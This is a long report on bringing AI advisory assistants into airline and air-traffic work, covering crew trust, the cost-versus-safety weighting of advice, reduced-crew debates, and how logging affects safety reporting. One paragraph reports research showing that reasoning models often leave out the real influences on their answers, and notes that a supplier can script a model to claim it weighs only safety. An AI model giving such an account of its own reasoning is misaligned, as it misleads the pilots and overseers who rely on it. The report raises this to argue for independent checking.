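| Safest airport, with cost only as a tie-breaker | X | X |

A safety minimum isn't always more cautious than a weighted sum. With the minimum at 0.65, the assistant still sends the crew to Y. Once an airport passes, its safety score no longer affects the choice, so an airport that scores 0.66 would beat one that scores 0.95 if it were slightly cheaper. On some days no airport may pass, so the rule also needs a fallback, presumably the safest airport available.

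For a diversion assistant, the best compromise is usually to rule out airports below a minimum level of safety, then rank the rest by a weighted sum that still includes safety. Pilots can understand the minimum and argue about where it should be. In an emergency such as a fire on board, the assistant should ignore cost. Regulations already set some limits, for example on weather and fuel, so the airline mostly decides how much margin to add.

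The contrail trial is an example of an openly stated trade-off. The planning software added up the costs of fuel, delays and overflight charges, and priced forecast contrail warming at $50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect. Flights qualified for contrail avoidance only if the forecast came to at least ten tonnes. At that threshold, eliminating the contrails was worth at most $500 in extra fuel and other costs. Because the $50 price is stated, people can dispute it without having to guess it. The dispatchers ranked their goals instead of trading them off, with safety first, efficiency second and contrails last, so some refusals were predictable.

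An assistant built with machine learning may have no explicit weight to publish. Kirwan (2024) points out that an assistant trained by people may adopt their tolerance for risk and their trade-offs between safety and productivity. If captains in the past favoured airports where the airline had a ground-handling contract, an assistant that learned from their diversions might favour them too, although nobody decided that it should. The airline can still check for this by running the assistant on several hundred stored cases in which the safest airport wasn't the cheapest, and counting how often it picks each. Most pilots would learn more from that count than from the code.

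### Fuel and climate advice in real operations

Several airlines have given staff advice that wasn't mainly meant to improve safety. Most of it went to dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and, at American Airlines, share operational control with the pilots.

World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021) reports on a six-month trial of Flyways. The tool recommended ways to save miles and fuel on 64% of the airline's mainline flights. Dispatchers accepted 32% of those recommendations, covering about a fifth of all mainline flights.

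Acceptance was lower in the American Airlines trial, which ran for 17 weeks on routes from the United States to Europe. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route to a treatment or a control group. On treatment routes, dispatchers saw one contrail-avoiding plan beside the ordinary ones. Of the 1,232 flights that qualified, dispatchers released the contrail plan for 190, or 15.4%, and 112 flights then flew it as planned. That is 9.1% of the qualifying flights, although Sankar and colleagues report 7.8%, which doesn't match their own counts. The contrail rate was 62% lower than in the control group on those 112 flights, but only 11.6% lower across all 1,232.

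In interviews, dispatchers gave practical reasons for not releasing more of the contrail plans, so their choices aren't evidence that they were indifferent to the climate. Some plans had the aircraft climb or descend in mid-flight, which dispatchers and pilots preferred not to do. The display showed the contrail regions only from above, so dispatchers found it hard to see why a plan changed altitude. A feature that helped them plan along the North Atlantic's organised tracks didn't work with the contrail plans. They also mentioned turbulence, and said they released fewer contrail plans when they were busy.

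But these reasons may be incomplete. Taking part was voluntary, and acceptance varied widely among dispatchers. Some may have thought that contrails were not their job, but the trial didn't measure what dispatchers believed it was for. Management's public account was more positive than the dispatchers'. Jill Blickstein, the airline's vice president of sustainability and a co-author of the paper, said the trial showed that filing and flying the alternative plans wasn't difficult, Newsday reports.

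A Cathay Pacific trial with the same aim had a very different result. Armada and Vogler (2026), in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*, report that it targeted more than 100 flights and that more than 80 of them followed contrail-avoiding routes. The airline sent forecasts directly to the flight deck, which may have helped. It may also have picked flights on which agreement was likely, whereas the American trial counted every flight that qualified. Acceptance rates depend so much on such details that they are a poor measure of what crews think of the assistant's purpose.

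The reasons for refusing are more useful. Flyways asks dispatchers why they rejected a plan so that the system can improve, according to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*. An operator could sort the answers into "unsafe today", "impractical" and "not worth it for this goal", of which only the last is about the assistant's purpose.

An older experiment, which didn't involve AI, shows how captains respond to an openly commercial goal. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) reports on an eight-month experiment with 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic. The airline measured three fuel-saving habits, such as taxiing after landing with an engine shut down, and all the captains knew they were being measured. Some also received feedback, others received feedback and personal targets, and a final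 group had targets plus a donation to charity for each one they met.

Measurement and targets both led captains to save more fuel, while the donation brought no clear further saving. So an airline doesn't need to present a fuel-saving assistant as a safety tool. Captains will work towards lower fuel use if the airline asks them to, at least when they remain free to decide against it on a given day. The experiment provides less evidence about advice that captains suspect of hiding a commercial goal, because the airline didn't hide its goal.

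### How staff explain an employer's motives

Staff often disagree about their employer's motives, even when it treats them all the same way. Nishii, Lepak and Schneider (2008), in *Employee Attributions of the "Why" of HR Practices*, studied this in a supermarket chain. Some employees thought management had adopted its personnel practices to improve service and look after staff, while others thought the aim was to cut costs and get more work out of people. The first group was more committed and satisfied.

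The study wasn't about AI, and unhappy employees may think worse of everything their employer does. But it is a reason not to assume that an assistant's purpose will be obvious from its design, since two pilots at the same airline can use the same diversion assistant and disagree about why they have it.

In early 2024 National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed about 2,300 nurses, and 60% disagreed with the statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses who share its worries were probably more likely to reply, so the 60% may well be too high for nurses in general.

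Another result from that survey suggests how such distrust might arise. Some hospitals use software to rate how much care each patient needs, and about two thirds of the nurses who worked with it said its ratings didn't match their own. A rating that is too low can justify putting fewer nurses on a ward. Nurses will probably conclude that the software is unreliable if it rates patients too high as often as too low, but they will suspect a motive if, say, 18 out of 20 mistakes save the hospital money. The hospital should check the direction of the errors before the nurses do.

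Airlines may start from a similar position. A Ghent University study of 6,900 pilots and cabin crew found that cost-cutting and profit chasing had "systemically weakened" safety at European airlines, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europe's air safety at risk amid cost-cutting and staff pressures, study warns*. Over half hesitated to challenge their airline on safety grounds. People with that experience will look for a cost motive behind a new assistant, and they may not tell management if they think they have found one.

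### Reduced-crew operations

Pilots are hardest to convince that an assistant is there for safety when they think it could replace one of them. Manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

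Aircraft manufacturers argue that, with new procedures and training, cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of the cruise, according to a study for EASA. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) lists the benefits supporters expect, including more flexible operations, lower costs and relief from a pilot shortage. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that each can rest, and a one-pilot cruise could make some of them unnecessary. Pilots can easily find the cost argument in industry reports such as *Meeting The Wave*, on pilot careers, in which the consultancy Oliver Wyman calls pilots "an increasingly expensive resource".

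Both proposals would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots is today. Equal safety isn't a reason to change, so the main reason must be something else. Pilots therefore have grounds to conclude that the purpose is economic, whatever the merits of the safety case.

Unions make this argument bluntly. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' associations' campaign against reduced crews in December 2026. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, calling the idea "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The case for two pilots is that they check each other's work, share the load when something goes wrong, and can take over if one collapses. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* adds the fear that cabin crew, ground staff and controllers will be next.

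These unions don't oppose all assistants. The ITF says AI should support a two-pilot crew. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the International Civil Aviation Organization that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for a missing one. An airline could therefore introduce an assistant for two-pilot crews with union support.

Critics have also questioned the unions' motives. View from the Wing's *The Co-Pilot Of Your Next Flight Might Be An AI*, an opinion piece on a travel blog, notes that the president of the largest US pilots' union called reduced crews the "single greatest existential threat to the piloting profession". He also called them the greatest threat to aviation safety. The union has jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but we can't judge from either motive whether one pilot is enough.

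EASA's research comes closer to answering that. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that a one-pilot cruise is as safe as normal two-pilot flying. It listed five main areas of concern:

- noticing that the lone pilot has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- grogginess in a pilot who has just woken up
- the loss of cross-checks between pilots
- physical needs, such as using the toilet

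EASA concluded only that equal safety had not been demonstrated with current cockpit designs. It did not show that flights would be less safe, so its conclusion is narrower than some of the campaigning suggests.

EASA's next plans matter more to an airline introducing an assistant. The regulator will now concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. In the longer term, it says, a "Smart Cockpit" that eases workload and monitors the pilots' alertness might be the basis for new kinds of operation, once data from two-pilot flights have shown its safety benefit. So data from an assistant that an airline buys today to help two pilots could later support removing one of them, and pilots who suspect this can cite EASA's statement.

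To deal with that suspicion, an airline could promise in writing that for a fixed period, say ten years, it won't use the assistant or its data to argue for smaller crews without the union's agreement. Saying that the assistant has nothing to do with crew numbers won't be enough. The airline should add that it can't make this promise for the manufacturer or for EASA. If management won't sign, pilots will correctly conclude that it wants to keep the option of smaller crews. If the airline does hope to fly with fewer pilots one day, it should say so at the start. Some pilots will refuse to cooperate, but more would refuse if they found out later.

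Saying little about a project also has risks. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that EASA's research project opened no LinkedIn account and stayed away from public events because the topic was so sensitive. It did consult pilots' associations in workshops and publish reports of them. As criticism grew, the project drafted answers to nine common questions, but in June 2025, about a year after it had offered to write them, they were still waiting for EASA's approval. Meanwhile, critics were free to explain the project's purpose in their own way.

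Kranich and colleagues asked 125 active, former and trainee pilots whether they would accept reduced crews, and about 81% rejected them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for one pilot during cruise and 1.59 for one pilot for the whole flight. Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews (correlation 0.32). Fear for their own jobs was not significantly correlated with acceptance (−0.07).

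Safety dominated the pilots' written comments, but the job result is only weak evidence that they aren't objecting because of their jobs. Answers to the job insecurity questions weren't very consistent with one another, even after the researchers dropped one question, and poor measurement tends to hide real relationships. With only 125 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.25 and +0.10. The questions were also about the pilot's own prospects, so they don't measure whether pilots believe the airline is doing this to save money. A pilot close to retirement may believe that without fearing unemployment.

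### Is a good record enough?

Some readers will object that crews will use an assistant that works and ignore one that doesn't, and will care very little what it is for. They are partly right. In a joint position paper with European pilots, IFALPA says that trust should follow from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training. Kirwan (2024) expects that a single really good "save" would make crews trust an assistant more, and that one bad call could seriously damage that trust.

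Nobody can judge how well an assistant performs without specifying a purpose, so a pilot who judges it "only by performance" has already assumed one. When the assistant recommends Y, for example, it performs well at keeping total costs down and less well at maximising the safety margin.

A fair test would keep the assistant's performance the same and change only what people know about its aims. Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, came close to this. They showed 320 people a video of a robot guard that checked visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. They varied whether the robot had made the right decision and, separately, what they told viewers about its intentions. Both affected how trustworthy people thought the robot was, so these judgments did not depend on performance alone.

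An earlier experiment, with a program that recommended products to shoppers, supports the same conclusion. Wang and Benbasat (2007) gave people different kinds of explanation in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*. Explanations of why the program asked its questions made people more likely to think it had their interests at heart, while explanations of the trade-offs between products made them more likely to think it was honest. These beliefs correspond to benevolence and integrity in the account of trust between people described earlier.

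Neither experiment involved a crew, and the participants had little or nothing at stake. The experiments show that a stated purpose can affect beliefs, but not that it will change how pilots act. The Virgin Atlantic result is a reason for caution, because adding a good cause to the captains' targets didn't clearly change what they did. The effect of purpose is probably strongest for advice that crews rarely see tested, such as advice on diversions.

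An airline could test this in a simulator without deceiving anyone. In the table above, a weighted sum that puts 0.8 on safety leads to the same choices as a safety minimum of 0.8. The airline could build both versions, pick cases in which they give identical advice, and truthfully describe one version to half the pilots and the other to the rest. If both groups follow the advice equally often and spend equally long checking it, the description of the assistant's aims made little difference to their behavior.

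Pilots can ask an assistant built on a language model about its aims, but a reply that it considered only safety is weak evidence. The model doesn't necessarily produce that reply by inspecting whatever led to the recommendation, and a supplier can instruct it to say that safety comes first. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, but a newer model's account of itself needs checking too, and the stored diversion cases are a good way to do it. With a fixed formula, such as the one in the German diversion app, the airline can print the actual scores and weights beside the advice.

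### When crews and management disagree about the purpose

The clearest warning sign is that crews treat advice that saves money differently from advice that doesn't. For example, pilots in a simulator might follow the assistant 92% of the time when it picks the airport that is both safest and cheapest, but only 60% of the time when it picks one that is cheaper and slightly less safe (invented figures). The pilots may distrust its motives, or they may be right that the advice is worse.

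To find out which, the airline can give the second set of cases to other pilots without showing them what the assistant recommended. If these pilots also choose a different airport about 40% of the time, the advice is the problem, and management should review the weights. If nearly all of them choose the airport the assistant recommended, the first group was probably rating the advice lower because it came from the assistant.

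Too much trust is harder to notice because nobody complains. The airline can ask pilots which goals the assistant takes into account and compare their answers with the actual list. Pilots who think it considers only safety, when it also considers passenger connections, will check its advice less than they should.

Management should answer the same question itself. If the head of safety says the assistant is for preventing accidents and the head of operations says it is for cutting delays, management has not yet decided, and crews will hear both answers.

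## Deciding what the assistant records, and what that does to safety reporting

An AI assistant often has to process crew data that nobody needs to keep. A tower assistant that checks readbacks must listen to the radio, for example, but it doesn't have to store the audio, attach a controller's name to it or let a supervisor search it. Management decides whether it does, and crews will take that decision as evidence of what the assistant is for. The decision may also change what they tell the safety department.

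### How the same log can help reporting or discourage it

Suppose a pilot reads back the wrong altitude and the controller misses it. The assistant flags the error ten seconds later, the controller corrects it, and no aircraft comes close to another. The assistant logs the time, the two altitudes and a clip of the audio.

If the controller alone can open the log, safety reports may improve. For example, at the end of a shift the assistant offers a partly completed report, and the controller adds that two aircraft had similar callsigns and that a colleague was covering two positions. Writing the report takes three minutes instead of twenty, so the controller files it. The safety department learns about an event it would otherwise have missed, along with the likely cause.

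Suppose the supervisor can open the log too, and brings up the missed readback at the controller's next appraisal. Controllers hear about this. They still report the events the assistant caught, because leaving one out would look bad, but they write down only what the log already shows. They no longer mention mistakes the assistant missed.

Both effects can occur in the same control tower, so the number of reports may rise while the reports become less useful. Often only the controller knows why the events in the log happened.

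Kirwan predicted in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* that an assistant could make reporting less work by passing crews' concerns straight to the safety department, though he thought people should still write the narrative. The assistant could also greatly increase the number of reports, depending on how serious an event must be for the assistant to report it. It could count how often crews work around a procedure, which might show that the procedure is out of date. As a "living" black box, it could record more of how crews reach decisions than today's recorders do.

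But crews might see an assistant that reports their errors as a "snitch" for management. They might also act and speak differently around it if anyone used its records in a disciplinary or criminal case. Kirwan writes that giving managers full access to the records would most likely be a "deal-breaker" for honest teamwork. This warning accompanies a statement about taking safety concerns to a manager, yet the three experts rated the assistant's likely impact on that statement as low. An operator should take the warning more seriously than the rating.

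Kirwan also fears that developers will consult the assistant's data instead of the crew when they change a system. This could reduce reporting even where nobody fears punishment, because people who think the data have replaced their opinion have less reason to write it down.

### Flight data monitoring as a model

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Airliners record their speed, height, control movements and much else. Airlines search these recordings for events such as an approach that was too fast, a practice called flight data monitoring. EU rules require it for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes and require it to be non-punitive.

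Typically, an analyst first sees the event without the pilots' names. If the analyst can't explain it from the data, a gatekeeper, often a pilot the union trusts, looks up who was flying, calls them, and passes on their explanation without naming them. The airline then tells all its pilots about any pattern it has found.

EASA's guidance says that management and crew representatives should both sign a document setting out these arrangements. The document should state the programme's aim, who may see the data, how long the airline keeps them, when a pilot may need extra training, and when a pilot loses confidentiality, for example after gross negligence. The arrangement protects pilots because the gatekeeper, who can't discipline anyone, knows who was flying, and the managers who could discipline them don't.

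An airline shouldn't assume that its existing agreement covers an assistant. Flight data mostly show what the aircraft did, but an assistant may also record what the pilots said, what they asked it and where they were looking. Removing the pilots' names protects them less than it seems to, because anyone with the flight number and the roster can identify them. The supplier may also hold the data on its own computers, where the airline's rules don't automatically apply.

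### What to agree before the assistant is switched on

The operator and the crew's representatives have five things to settle.

| Decision | Reason to allow more | Reason to allow less | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant captures | Conversation and gaze can explain a mistake | Crews may stop thinking aloud | Its advice, the data behind it and the crew's response |
| Who holds the data | Managers can act quickly | Managers may go looking for faults | The safety department or an outside body |
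| Who may identify a person | Events often make no sense without the crew's account | Anyone who knows the names can pass them on | One gatekeeper whom both sides accept |
| How long the operator keeps the data | Rare problems take years to show up | Old logs can resurface in unrelated disputes | Names for as short a time as the law and follow-up allow; data without names for longer |
| What anyone may use the data for | Discipline can remove a reckless pilot, and more data can improve the product | Crews who expect either use may be less open | Safety only, with any exceptions agreed in advance |

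Discipline is the hardest of these to settle. An employer can't reasonably ignore evidence of reckless flying, and just culture doesn't require it to. The agreement should specify who decides whether a case is serious enough for discipline, preferably a small panel that includes a crew representative. If the head of operations can decide alone, crews will expect discipline to spread to less serious cases.

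Product development needs its own clause because data that a supplier wants for a good safety reason can also be used to develop products. For example, logs of ignored advice could show that a diversion assistant handles strong crosswinds badly, but the supplier could also use them to build a product for single-pilot aircraft. An airline can send the supplier the logs needed to fix a fault and still require a separate agreement for any other use.

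The parties also have to decide whether the assistant files reports by itself. Automatic filing catches events that a tired crew would never get round to reporting. A draft that the crew can correct, complete or delete produces fewer reports but probably better ones. For voluntary reports the draft is the better choice, because the crew's explanation is the part that the log can't supply. (Crews can't delete their way out of reports that the law requires.)

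### What pilots demand, and the case for wider use

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations in Europe, say that pilots agree to flight data monitoring on condition that it is used only for safety monitoring and investigation, and that the data don't leave the programme without further specific consent. They want the same conditions for data that feed AI systems, with consent given collectively, safeguards set by regulators and periodic oversight. They rule out using these data in criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals.

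The two bodies also want a legal agreement to compensate pilots collectively if a system built on their data makes a profit, and they don't want manufacturers to pool that data for commercial purposes. These demands have less to do with safety reporting than the others, and an operator can negotiate them separately. The two bodies want participation to be voluntary when sensors measure heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. That is hard to guarantee, because a pilot may not feel free to refuse an employer's request.

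Yet ECA and IFALPA themselves want it to be possible to reconstruct reliably what an AI system showed its user at any given time, which requires a fairly detailed log. A pilot who followed bad advice would need that record as much as an investigator would. So the two sides agree that some recording is necessary, and can concentrate on who may see it.

Accident investigators want more recorded, including cockpit video, which the US accident investigation board has requested for more than twenty years. After an Air India aircraft crashed in 2025, the voice recorder had one pilot asking the other about cutting off the fuel supply, and the other denying it. Willie Walsh, head of the airline association IATA, said that video might well "significantly assist investigators", according to Mexico Business News' *IATA Backs Cockpit Cameras After Air India Crash Report*. He was speaking personally,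 not for IATA, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Airline Boss Backs Cockpit Cameras After Deadly Air India Crash* (2025).

After a 2023 helicopter crash in Australia, video helped investigators determine that the pilot had been distracted, according to The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate*. Two US pilots' unions still oppose cameras because of privacy and because airlines might use the footage to discipline pilots.

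The debate over cockpit video recorders returned in autumn 2026, when a flydubai co-pilot apparently stabbed the captain on the way to Tel Aviv. The aircraft fell more than 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds, according to The National's *Flydubai incident renews debate over cockpit video recorders* (2026). Video could show investigators what happened in such a case, but it wouldn't stop an attack if people watched it only afterwards.

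Some employers may therefore want live data on pilots' state of mind. The Germanwings co-pilot who killed 150 people in 2015 had depression that his employer didn't know about (eNCA, *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly*, 2026). But an assistant probably couldn't recognise such a pilot from heart rate or voice. Deliberate crashes are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. If, for example, one pilot in 100,000 were dangerous, a detector that caught every dangerous pilot but also flagged 1% of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless pilots for each dangerous one. The other pilots would learn to hide anything that might trigger it.

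Investigators may need cockpit recordings, but that doesn't justify giving employers routine access to them. An aircraft can store video or audio in a crash-protected recorder that only investigators may open, and only after a serious event. If a cockpit assistant uses a camera, the airline should restrict access to the recordings in the same way, or it will have introduced cockpit video without a debate about whether to allow it.

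### What the law protects

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 is the main protection for people who report. It requires pilots, controllers and others to report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours, and it also protects voluntary reports. Organisations may use the information only for aviation safety, not to assign blame. An employer may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. Each organisation must also adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

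These protections were written for reports by people, and a log that an assistant creates automatically isn't obviously a report. The regulation bars states from prosecuting unintentional breaches that they learn about *only* because somebody reported them, and even that is subject to national criminal law. This protection may not apply if the log has already revealed the breach. The ban on penalties by employers also covers only information that a reporter supplied, so a controller could file an honest report and still be disciplined based on the log of the same event. The operator's own agreement should therefore give the log the same protection as a report.

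No agreement with an employer binds a court. EU accident investigation law protects cockpit recordings, but the competent national authority can release them if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to safety investigations. Employers should state in the agreement that recordings may be released despite its terms. This risk is also a reason to record less, because a court can't order the release of audio that was never recorded. The agreement must still forbid deleting evidence after an incident.

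The EU's AI Act adds protection against some kinds of monitoring by banning systems that infer workers' emotions on the job, except for medical or safety reasons. Kirwan, writing before the Act was final, wondered whether such a ban would leave room for aviation. The Act's introductory text excludes detecting fatigue in pilots from emotion recognition but lists surprise as an emotion, so FOCUS, the prototype that detects startle, might need the safety exception. FOCUS would be much easier to defend as help for a startled pilot than as a source of scores for the pilot's personnel file.

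AI that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate staff falls into the Act's high-risk category. Employers have to inform workers and their representatives before they use such a system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An advisory tool could fall into this category if managers start using its logs to rate staff. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so operators will need to check the current dates. AI built into certified aircraft mostly comes under EASA's rules instead.

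### Does monitoring make people report less?

Some of the most direct evidence concerns legal protection, not AI. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own errors. Parliament then made the reports confidential and exempted the controllers from penalties. In the first year, the country's air traffic provider received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection doesn't explain the whole increase. But the controllers had very likely seen more than 15 events worth reporting the year before.

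Studies of electronic monitoring usually measure what people do, not what they report. Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed hand-washing at 42 hospitals that tracked it electronically. Compliance rose considerably when monitoring began, then started to decline after about two years. In units that stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Some staff may have come to see hand-washing as something they did for the monitor. Safety departments have reason to worry that staff could come to see reporting the same way, although this study didn't measure reporting.

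The best argument for letting employers see live data comes from trucking. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system that watches drivers' eyes for signs of drowsiness. Warning the driver reduced fatigue events by 66%, and alerting the employer as well reduced them by 95%. An operator that keeps all such data from managers may be giving up some of that safety benefit. The study counted drowsy episodes, so it can't show whether drivers became more or less willing to tell their employer that they were too tired to drive.

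Monitoring can also make people behave worse. In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues gave participants a chance to cheat. Those who had been told they were under surveillance cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were being treated fairly. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found the opposite in 392 American restaurants, where software that flagged suspicious transactions reduced theft by staff. A greater risk of being caught deters waiters from stealing because they know they are breaking a rule. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes in the same way, and those are what most safety reports are about.

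Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) is closer to the problem of silence. Workers at a Chinese phone factory knew faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were watching. When the researcher put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%. The workers had kept quiet about improvements, which are much easier to admit to than errors. The study didn't involve electronic monitoring, but a controller with a better, unofficial way to handle a busy sector would probably hide it from a recording assistant for the same reason.

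Pilots already have experience with information that could put them out of work, because a mental health diagnosis can lead to the loss of their medical certificate. Perkins and Mattioli (2026), in *CRMSON*, report on a survey of 1,577 pilots and controllers from six continents, only 12% of whom had used mental health support. Psychological barriers to using it, including fear of punishment and doubts about confidentiality, came up about twice as often as structural ones.

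*Beyond Endurance* (Hasan, Enman and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, apparently from the same survey. About 65% of respondents agreed that they had avoided mental health care because of career concerns, and 87% rarely or never told colleagues or supervisors about mental health problems. These figures are approximate, because the sample size is given as 1,362 but some questions have over 1,650 answers. The 87% may include people who had no problem to tell anyone about, so the 65% is better evidence of fear. US airline pilots interviewed for *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* (Cross and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar fear, and few were willing to discuss mental health in case others singled them out.

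In a French survey of 1,220 airline pilots, *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, about 28% didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. But 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that it wouldn't affect their career. This suggests that a credible promise could lead many more pilots to report. However, these are only pilots' predictions of what they would do, and reporting a health problem differs from reporting an operational error, because a pilot who reports a missed checklist item doesn't usually risk a medical certificate.

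Perkins and Mattioli instead propose an AI coach that pilots can talk to in confidence. Over 50 aviation professionals compared it with four public language models, and 82% preferred it. The developers ran this test themselves, and a preference for one chatbot over another doesn't show that pilots would tell either one about a serious problem. Whether they would disclose one probably depends on who can read the conversations.

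Among these surveys, the scenario closest to a cockpit assistant is EASA's, in which an AI system monitors a lone pilot's body. Berlenga reports that 44% of those who answered distrusted the promise that their data would stay private and 37% trusted it, yet 52% would accept the monitoring. Some respondents would therefore accept it without trusting the promise, so crews' acceptance of monitoring doesn't show that they trust their airline's data rules.

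This scenario also drew more objections than any of the other seven, with 580 of the 2,395 points. The largest group concerned effects on people, such as intrusion and threats to careers. Among the 129 points about data, the most common demand was for assurance that the data would serve a good purpose. One respondent wrote that if employers could use the data against pilots, it "will immediately be the end of this initiative". Respondents were imagining single-pilot flying, so some of their hostility was probably about the absence of a second pilot. The survey had no question about whether monitoring would change what they report.

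The combined evidence makes it likely that fear of consequences suppresses reporting and that credible protection increases it. How much an AI assistant would affect reporting is unknown, so an operator will have to measure it.

### Counting reports after the assistant arrives

The number of reports can be misleading because an assistant also changes how many events the operator knows about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline's systems detected 100 events in the year before an assistant arrived, and crews reported 60 of them. The next year, the airline detected 160 events and crews reported 72. Reports rose by 20%, but the share of detected events that crews reported fell from 60% to 45%.

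Management could announce that reporting has improved and the union could announce that it has collapsed, each with correct arithmetic. To find out more, the airline should separate the events that its old systems would have detected from those that only the assistant can detect. The same totals could arise in very different ways:

| Type of event | Reported before | Reported after, case A | Reported after, case B |
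|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems would have detected it | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Only the assistant can detect it | – | 12 of 60 (20%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 72 of 160 (45%) | 72 of 160 (45%) |

In case A, crews report the old kinds of event as often as before. The new kinds may be too minor to report, and there's no sign that the assistant has discouraged reporting. In case B, crews report fewer events of the old kinds. They may be afraid to report, or may also think a report is pointless when the assistant has already logged the event. Heavier workload or a longer reporting form could also reduce reporting. A comparison fleet would again help rule out airline-wide causes, and interviews could help distinguish fear from a belief that reports are redundant.

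False detections can also lower the measured reporting rate. If 40 of the 160 events never happened, crews reported 72 of 120, which is still 60%. The airline should have somebody check a random sample of detections before it draws any conclusion about crews.

The calculation leaves out reports of things that no system can detect, such as a misunderstanding that the pilots cleared up between themselves. The airline should count these reports separately, because they are a better test of candour. Someone may notice if a pilot doesn't report a logged event, but nobody will notice if the pilot doesn't report a private misunderstanding. A fall from 50 such reports a year to 30 would worry a good safety manager more than the fall from 60% to 45%.

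Matching reports to logged events reveals who didn't report, so the gatekeeper should do the matching and pass on only totals. If managers start asking individual pilots why they failed to report an event, the matching will give crews a reason to feel watched, which is the problem it was meant to detect.

Some warning signs appear in the reports. Crews may admit fewer of their own mistakes, or repeat the log almost word for word without saying why anything happened. Other signs appear at work, for example when controllers wait to talk until they are in the corridor, or someone tapes over a camera. The operator should also record each time anyone identifies a crew member from the assistant's data, and publish the number and the reasons. If a manager who is not on the agreed list has looked at the data, the operator should tell crews before they hear about it from anyone else.

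## How crews learn in trials and training how far to trust an assistant

Before crews use an assistant, they judge it by what colleagues say about it and who built it. Once they start using it, they gain some experience of their own, and after months or years they may also learn which cases it tends to get wrong. A pilot might know, for example, that a diversion assistant handles thunderstorms well but is slow to detect a closed runway. Knowing this is more useful than a general belief that the assistant is good, because it tells the pilot when to check.

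Trials and training can help crews learn sooner how far to trust an assistant, but they can also make crews more confident without making them any better at spotting bad advice.

### Auto-GCAS, a system that takes the controls

One of the fullest records of how pilots come to trust a system concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. It is designed for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from high g-forces. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, without using machine learning. About 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off.

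Auto-GCAS took 30 years to reach ordinary squadrons. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, write that work began in 1984 and that by 1996 the Air Force had no money left for it, so the team turned to Sweden for help. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study then found that ground-warning systems hadn't reduced the rate at which pilots flew into the ground, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The programme then got its own funding, and F-16 squadrons began to receive the system in 2014.

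Some of the delay came from the Air Force's priorities. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports from interviews that combat systems often got money before safety systems. Some people in the Air Force also believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", so a good pilot wouldn't need Auto-GCAS. Supporters therefore presented it as an improvement for combat as well as for safety. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) also describes "fierce resistance" from many pilots, despite the lives the system might save.

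The designers had anticipated the pilots' main worry, that the system would interfere. They followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

### What the test pilots thought

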